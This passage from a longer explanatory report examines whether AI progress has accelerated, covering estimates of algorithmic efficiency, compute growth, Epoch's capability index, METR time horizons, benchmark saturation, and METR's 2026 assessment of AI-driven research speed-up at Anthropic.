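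*k* is the least certain part of the estimate. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold annual savings, but the third gives twentyfold. Allowing for all the uncertainty, the researchers' range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took a more direct approach. For each of several capability levels, it tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that level so far. The compute needed fell about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of these trends, and 16-fold at the median. These figures measure how fast developers catch up with a level already reached. Catching up may be easier than moving ahead, partly because a small model can learn from a larger one's output.

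Trends based on a handful of models can also be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extending that one-month change to a full year would imply a 5^12-fold reduction in compute, or more than 200 million times. A researcher who gave this example in Epoch AI's newsletter estimated the true rate at around 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

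The estimates rise from 1.7 times a year for image recognition up to 2019, to 3 or 4 times for language models, and then to 10 or even 60 times. They come from different tasks and methods. Some of the later ones also include gains from the extra training that developers now give a model after its initial training, which some earlier estimates left out. The newsletter's author thinks progress may have sped up in recent years, but the estimates can't establish that.

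It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from new ideas. By one widely used estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the source of that gain by training small models with particular innovations removed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. They estimated that untested ones contributed less than another factor of 10, which left most of the gain unexplained.

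Their proposed explanation is that some innovations save more compute as models grow. Around 2017, researchers began to replace LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. In Gundlach's experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the models of 2023 accounts for a total 3,360-fold reduction in the compute needed. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this reduction comes from the transformer and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

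A laboratory that adopted transformers in 2017 and then invented nothing could therefore still have recorded rising efficiency every year, as long as it trained larger and larger models and compared them with LSTMs. If it had compared them with its first transformer, it would have recorded no gain. On this view, part of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from spending more on compute.

The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the experiments used about 100,000 times less compute than the models to which the researchers applied the results. According to the Epoch newsletter, better training data also explains a large part of the gain. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

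### Are the gains getting more expensive?

Progress that looks steady may be getting harder if it depends on inputs that multiply every year. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made this case for research in general in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The four economists measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Chip density kept doubling about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of more than 18. The economists found similar declines in farming and medicine.

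AI fits this pattern in at least one way. In Ho and colleagues' equation, every tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 points to a model's capability score. Going from 10 units of compute to 100 therefore adds as much as going from 1 to 10, but requires ten times as much extra compute. Epoch AI estimates that about two thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade came from making them larger. Grace had found a similar pattern in Go, where each doubling of hardware added less to a program's rating than the one before.

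This does not show that AI progress is slowing. Bloom and his colleagues studied technologies that kept improving at a steady rate because companies kept adding researchers, and a faster chip is just as useful to its buyer however many people it took to design. Their method is also hard to apply to AI, because calculating research productivity requires a growth rate, and the growth rate of AI ability depends on the scale used to measure it. Even "the same amount" of capability in Ho's equation may be more useful at the top of the scale than at the bottom, just as the last few points of accuracy matter most to someone who relies on a translation.

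Rising costs matter more for how long progress can last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that if training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, the largest models of 2030 could use roughly 3,000 times as much as those of early 2026. If developers run out of money, chips or electricity before then, progress would probably slow, and it would slow even more if Gundlach and colleagues are right that many efficiency gains appear only in larger models. The slowdown could be smaller because better data can improve models without much more compute, and AI systems might take over part of the research.

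### The pace of 2011 against today's

Multiplying the growth in training compute by the growth in algorithmic efficiency gives a rough combined rate. Before 2010, compute grew about 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms contributed between half as much as compute and the same amount, as in Grace's six areas, the combined growth was about 1.8- to 2.3-fold a year, or roughly one doubling. Today compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency, on a cautious estimate, 3-fold. The combined growth is about 13-fold a year, or nearly four doublings.

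The sum uses Grace's ratio, which comes from areas that were mostly not machine learning, and it counts some gains twice if efficiency depends on scale. But even with no gain in efficiency, today's figure would be more than two doublings a year, so it is fairly safe to say that the effort behind AI now grows much faster than it did before deep learning. This does not show that AI's abilities improve two or four times as fast.

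Much of that change had already happened by about 2012, when compute was growing roughly as fast as it is now and image recognition had begun to improve much faster. The argument that progress has been faster since 2011 therefore depends largely on a change that came within a year or two of that date. Few people in 2011 had much reason to expect it. Watson's builders had reported that their progress was slowing, and that year's best ImageNet program had cut the previous winner's error rate by less than a tenth.

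## Have AI capabilities grown faster since 2023?

Many people now believe that AI progress, which sped up in about 2012, has sped up again in the last few years. The recent period is easier to study because testers have given the same language models dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. The analysis, mostly by Epoch AI and METR, provides fairly good evidence that progress in mathematics and programming sped up in 2024, but weak evidence about other kinds of work.

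### One scale for many tests

Most benchmarks soon become saturated, meaning that the best systems score near the maximum. To follow progress for longer, Ho and colleagues joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. Alongside each model's capability score, *C*, they gave each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, and assumed that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

This is the same logistic curve that turned Maria's total into a probability of default. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are similar in difficulty, because a model that can answer one can answer most of the others.

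Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. Those scores alone can't show how far apart the models are. But suppose a third model takes both tests and scores 95% on the easy one and 5% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 3, the third model's capability must be about one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore about two units harder, and the new model is about two units more capable than the old one, although they never took the same test.

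With real data, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

Each equal step on this scale multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. With a slope of 3, one unit multiplies the odds by about 20, which raises a model's chance of answering correctly from 5% to 50%, or from 50% to 95%. A steady rise in the ECI therefore means that the odds multiply at a constant rate, and an acceleration means that this rate increases.

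No single number can fully describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Their benchmarks probably also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the ECI mainly measures progress in those areas.

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI tested for an acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% range is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

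Fitting two lines to data can show a bend where there is none. Epoch AI used tests that penalise the extra flexibility of a second line, and two lines still fit better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled versions of the data. Ho and colleagues were less confident in a similar method of their own. On simulated data in which progress never sped up, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

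The individual scores help explain the bend. The record rose only 1.5 points in 13 months, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose 15 points in eight months, reaching 142.3 with OpenAI's o1 by December 2024.

o1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first version, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the bend. The method may explain part of that gap, since two lines that have to meet can fit a sudden jump only by starting to climb before it. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, had already scored 132.3 in May 2024, so reasoning models were probably not the only cause.

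The faster pace continued after reasoning models arrived. From o1 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record rose 11.7 points in 11 months, or nearly 13 points a year. If the earlier jump had been a one-off gain, the rate should have fallen back to about 8 points a year.

Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The faster pace has therefore lasted about two years, but Epoch's figures show no second acceleration in 2026. Anthropic may be an exception. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR found the company's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October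 2025.

### Measuring progress by length of task

METR uses a more intuitive unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. It times people on tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Its first collection ranged from one-step jobs that take a person a few seconds to research problems designed to take an expert eight hours. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

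Suppose a model has even odds of completing a four-hour task, and each doubling of task length halves its odds. Its odds are then 1 to 2 (a 33% chance) on an eight-hour task and 4 to 1 (80%) on a one-hour task. Its 50% time horizon is four hours, and its 80% time horizon is one hour. These lengths are how long the tasks take humans, and the model may take much less time.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for several leading models:

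| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling about every six months. It then grew 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every three and a half months.

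METR's estimates also depend on the starting date. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A later start better reflects the current pace but leaves fewer models to estimate it from, so one unusually strong model can change the estimate.

The newest values are the least certain. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the collection has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At the bottom of that range, it would be no better than GPT-5.2. According to Lee, David Rein, also of METR,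 has stressed how noisy the measurement is.

For these reasons, METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable on those tasks, so it could say only that the horizon of Anthropic's next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours.

In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

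### Is a longer task a harder one?

Marcus's main complaint in *The latest AI scaling graph* is that human working time is a poor measure of difficulty. One METR task, a payment-processing program, took experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. Its specification runs to 3,000 words, which a person needs time to absorb but a model can process almost at once. Tasks that are quick for people can also be hard for models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that in spring 2025, models that could complete 50-minute programming tasks failed nearly all the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, many of which take people a few minutes.

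Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Marcus's objection therefore has some force for short tasks but less for long ones.

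Raising an AI model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models made most of the easier increase between GPT-4 and o1, so their horizons probably grew faster than their ability in those years. Their horizons have grown even faster since then, although the increases have been harder to make. If Fithian is right, the speed-up after 2024 was larger than the doubling times suggest.

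### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Models have outgrown other tests as well as METR's tasks. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the set saturated.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, have risen almost as fast. According to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% that September. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. Benchmark scores therefore depend partly on the software around the model.

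Rapid saturation is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems, because it also depends on a benchmark's design. In the ECI formula, going from 5% to 95% on a test with a slope of 3 takes about two units of capability, or about three and a half years at the long-run rate of 0.55 units a year estimated by Ho and colleagues. On a test with a slope of 6, it would take half as long at the same pace of AI progress. Designers also choose how difficult a test is, and one that models can nearly pass at release won't last long. The ECI is meant to account for both slope and difficulty, but a simple comparison of how long old and new benchmarks lasted accounts for neither.

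### Predicting later models from earlier ones

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still be wrong about the future. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, therefore judged curves by how well they predicted results they had not yet been fitted to. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
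- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, representing constant progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and a third allowed a straight line to bend once if the data justified it. The other five grew steeper over time, some only gently. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Because the time horizons were expressed as logarithms, a straight line on that measure means a constant doubling time, and a steepening curve means a shrinking one.

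For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the scores of the following six months. They then repeated this process, adding the next score each time. The best curve was the one with the smallest average error. They also tried several ways of preparing the data, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and reached the same broad conclusions.

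The straight line was not the best predictor on three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index). Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This is better evidence of acceleration than the bend in the ECI alone, because it separates the initial jump from the faster trend and finds both. But the three measures are not independent, since they all rely heavily on mathematics or programming.

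Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the test can't show whether AI progress has settled into a faster steady pace or is still accelerating. It also can't isolate the cause, because in the same few months developers began training models with more reinforcement learning and letting them use more computing power on each answer.

The straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2, possibly because developers had not trained their models for such tight limits. Another possible reason is that the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

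The faster trend could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the pace to developers scaling up reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on compute. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by expanding its total training compute by 9%. If the share is already 50%, the same increase requires 5.5 times the total. The 2026 readings don't yet show a slowdown, but the argument is a good reason not to extend the current trend many years ahead.

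In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd was similarly cautious about the strong models of early 2026. Mythos seemed to be ahead of the trend on programming tasks, but Todd noted that a single model changes the best estimate of a trend very little. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring later gains forward.

### Tasks a computer can mark

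Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, or run code to see whether it passes its tests, millions of times during training. It is much harder to check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Benchmarks also need automatic marking, so they tend to measure the skills that developers can most easily train.

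Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, found that reasoning models brought the most striking gains in areas where answers are easy to verify. For example, the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25% in about the first ten months of 2025. Epoch AI likewise warned that the acceleration it had found might not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

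METR's tasks have the same bias. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises them as contrived and objects that the people whose completion times set the scale were a small and biased sample. METR had acknowledged that its tasks differ from ordinary work. For example, they don't involve other agents, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake.

METR tried to measure this by rating the "messiness" of its longer tasks on a scale from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Results were fairly consistent between the tidier and messier tasks, which is mildly reassuring, but the trend may not hold for tasks that score above 8.

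The November 2026 update included tasks that call for more judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as saying he was not surprised.

These results show that models are still weak at such tasks, but not that they are improving slowly. If a model designs useless evaluations today, earlier models may have been even worse at it in 2023, and nobody has a long series of scores to compare. The evidence therefore can't show whether progress has accelerated on work that needs judgement.

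### Half the time is not reliable

A 50% chance of success is useful if checking the result is quick and a failed attempt does little harm. It isn't enough for a job with many stages. If a job has five stages and a system gets each one right half the time, it completes the job only 3% of the time. At 80% per stage, it succeeds 33% of the time. It needs about 98% per stage to reach 90% overall.

Time horizons are much shorter at higher standards of reliability. Todd put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about one hour, compared with more than ten hours at 50%. However, as Witkin acknowledges, the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. The choice of threshold therefore affects estimates of what models can do much more than estimates of how fast they are improving.

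The figures are even lower when they are based on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting ECI scores into time horizons gives estimates 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

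Part of that gap comes from how the two kinds of task are timed. METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer needs, while someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this still leaves a three- or fourfold gap. The company data are more useful than the benchmark for deciding what work to hand over to AI.

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of AI agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. But Naam argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. A few months is too short to settle whether progress has sped up, and OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models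 improved.

### Compared with 2012

As in 2012, the pace changed when developers began using a new training method, which nearly all of them soon adopted. Bengio and colleagues wrote that by October 2025, all major general-purpose models used reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

The speedup in 2012 looks larger than the one in 2024. On the scale behind the ECI, which measures progress by how fast the odds of a correct answer multiply, ImageNet winners improved between four and five times as fast from 2012 to 2015 as they had in 2011. The ECI's rate of increase slightly less than doubled in 2024. This comparison is rough because the ImageNet contest provides only one year of progress before 2012 and covers only one task.

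Training compute also began growing more than three times as fast around 2010, and there was no comparable change in 2024. Bengio and colleagues noted that the gains from reasoning models came largely without bigger training runs. The recent acceleration is therefore probably real, but progress was already fast when it began, whereas the 2012 acceleration came when hand-designed image recognition had stopped improving.

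## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and much of that work goes into building the next model. If the next model is better at research, the one after it should arrive sooner. This feedback loop might explain why Anthropic's models have recently been improving faster. The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026.

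### What keeps the loop going

Suppose researchers need 12 months to build the first generation of an AI system without help from AI, and each generation doubles their speed. The second generation would take six months if it needed no more work than the first. But research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, as Bloom and his fellow economists found in chip design. The table shows how long each generation would take, depending on how much more work it needs than the one before.

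| Work compared with the previous generation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 41 months |

Progress keeps accelerating only if each generation speeds up research by more than the next one adds to the work. If the speedup is smaller than that, each generation takes longer than the last, even though AI may still be extremely useful. In the bottom row, the fourth generation takes about three and a half years with AI's help and would take 27 without it. Evidence that AI makes researchers much more productive therefore doesn't show that progress can keep accelerating.

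AI also can't speed up every part of research. An experiment that occupies a cluster of chips for a week still takes a week, however quickly AI wrote the code. If coding takes up half of a project and becomes 12 times as fast while the rest stays the same, the whole project goes only 1.85 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. That was up from the low single digits before Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's leaders put Claude's share above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less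 than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those percentages.

These shares don't measure speed. A programmer who has Claude write every line might finish in half the time, or might spend the time saved correcting Claude's mistakes. The amount of code is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

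Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implies. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, finish twice as many projects, and so produce at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise suggests that code can partly replace other work, for instance when a researcher automates a check that people once did by hand. Every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves.

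That conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If Claude uses three lines where a person would have used one, the eightfold rise shrinks to less than threefold. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that the reasoning also seems to assume that no code is wasted. Other METR staff disagree with the conclusion. Kwa said that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

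Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. By October, staff using the company's best internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what they had claimed for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

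METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into answering informal polls on the messaging service Slack, and because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its earlier finding that such self-reports are often unreliable.

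METR (2026) also ran its own survey, asking technical workers separately how much AI tools had increased their speed and the value of what they produced. The distinction matters because people may use faster tools to do things they would otherwise not have bothered with. The 349 respondents reported a median rise in value of 1.4 to 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but METR doubted that the true gain was that large.

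### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Polls can't show whether the models are improving faster, so METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They gave the company a report of about 100 pages, and METR published a redacted version on 5 November.

Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reprints METR's account of what it saw. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

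Anthropic rates its models on its own version of the ECI, Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. METR found that those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR offered this wider range as a judgement, though thezvi calls it a confidence interval. The range of 1.5 to 2.8 comes from fitting a trend to one index, so it can't account for the possibility that the index is misleading.

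The result surprised METR's team. They had expected diminishing returns and the need for ever more compute to prevent a marked acceleration, unless Anthropic greatly increased another input to its research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration, though Anthropic may have kept adding compute. In Ho and colleagues' equation, multiplying compute by five every year adds the same amount to a model's capability each year. Compute can therefore speed up progress only if its own growth rate rises, which METR ruled out.

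Something else must have changed, but it need not be AI. A company can also hire more researchers, find better training data or give its staff more computing power for experiments. METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It put AI's share at about 80%, an estimate it called highly uncertain, according to Infobae. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

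Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, rather than by contributing entirely on its own. That helps explain how employees could claim a 12-fold gain when the pace had only doubled. They may have exaggerated, or the gain may apply to only part of what progress requires, as in the example where only coding became 12 times as fast.

### Why outsiders can miss the change

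Epoch AI's public index shows no new acceleration in 2026. METR's result is compatible with that, partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

When a company delays releasing its models, the public can't see its most recent progress. If the delay grows, progress also looks slower than it is. Suppose a company's models improve by 2 points a month. It finishes one model in January and releases it in March, then finishes another in July but holds it back until November for safety tests. The second model is 12 points better and was finished six months after the first, but customers see that gain over eight months, a rate of 1.5 points a month.

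Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR said its estimate was higher because it included data from newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

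The estimate also depends on when the faster period begins. When Anthropic first measured Mythos Preview in April, it found a speed-up of 1.9 times if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it changed with Opus 4.6. The larger figure relied on only about two months of progress. METR had more recent data, but a year is still a short time to establish a new rate.

Another reason for the difference is that the ECI record tracks the best model from any developer. If one company leads with 160 points and a rival climbs from 140 to 160 in a year, twice its previous rate, the rival has sped up but the record hasn't changed. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the recent speed-up could be Anthropic catching up.

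Revenue figures have a similar problem. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate increases. The figures are evidence of strong demand for AI, but not of faster improvement in the companies' models.

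METR's finding is about one company, so it doesn't show that AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed, or that OpenAI's and Google's use of AI has had the same effect.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. Its conclusions did depend on that material. METR also said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than it would like.

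Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help other developers speed up too. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how it is doing under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

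That analysis will need careful reading, because Anthropic's previous public account was less informative than its private one. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

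In the public report, "not yet by a factor of 2" could have meant a factor of 1.3 or 1.9. METR said the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The difference also matters for safety, because Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further than they did. Based on her reading of their findings and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

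METR is not fully independent of AI companies, which give it access to their models and let it use them for free. But it is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for such assessments. Anthropic's incentives were mixed. It was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly, while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

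Later assessments may be easier to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees the kind of access its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Under that separate arrangement, METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of how the models work.

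### From helping researchers to replacing them

AI assistance can double the pace of research without creating a self-sustaining loop. If people still have to choose the questions, judge the results and wait for experiments, those tasks will take up a growing share of the total time as AI speeds up the rest. For acceleration to continue, AI would have to take over those tasks too, or make people much faster at them.

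In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and newer models may do better. But these results suggest that writing research code and producing research worth keeping are different abilities, so the share of code that Claude writes is a poor guide to how close AI development is to running without people.

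Naam's doubts about AI's performance on real work support the same conclusion. At OpenAI, success on such work rose more slowly than benchmarks predicted. Anthropic's index relies on tasks that are easy to check, which METR listed among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. If AI improves twice as fast at passing tests but not at deciding which experiments to run, the next round of research will gain less than the index suggests.

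METR also listed reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seemed to have risen further recently, Anthropic's index had sometimes understated improvements in practical usefulness, and AI was taking over more research tasks. METR saw no strong evidence that a lack of data, compute or new algorithmic ideas would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it had little confidence in its final assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outside researchers can't judge whether that assessment is too optimistic.

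Compute could still limit how much AI speeds up its own development. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many algorithmic gains appear only in larger models, even an AI that excelled at research would need bigger training runs to benefit from its ideas. Those runs require more chips and power stations, which take time to build however good the research code is.

The doubling at Anthropic could mean that AI's help has raised the pace to a new level, where it will stay until something else changes, or that AI's help will keep raising the pace with each generation. One year of faster growth isn't enough to tell which. A pace that kept rising over several generations, without a matching rise in the growth of staff or compute, would be stronger evidence for a self-sustaining loop.

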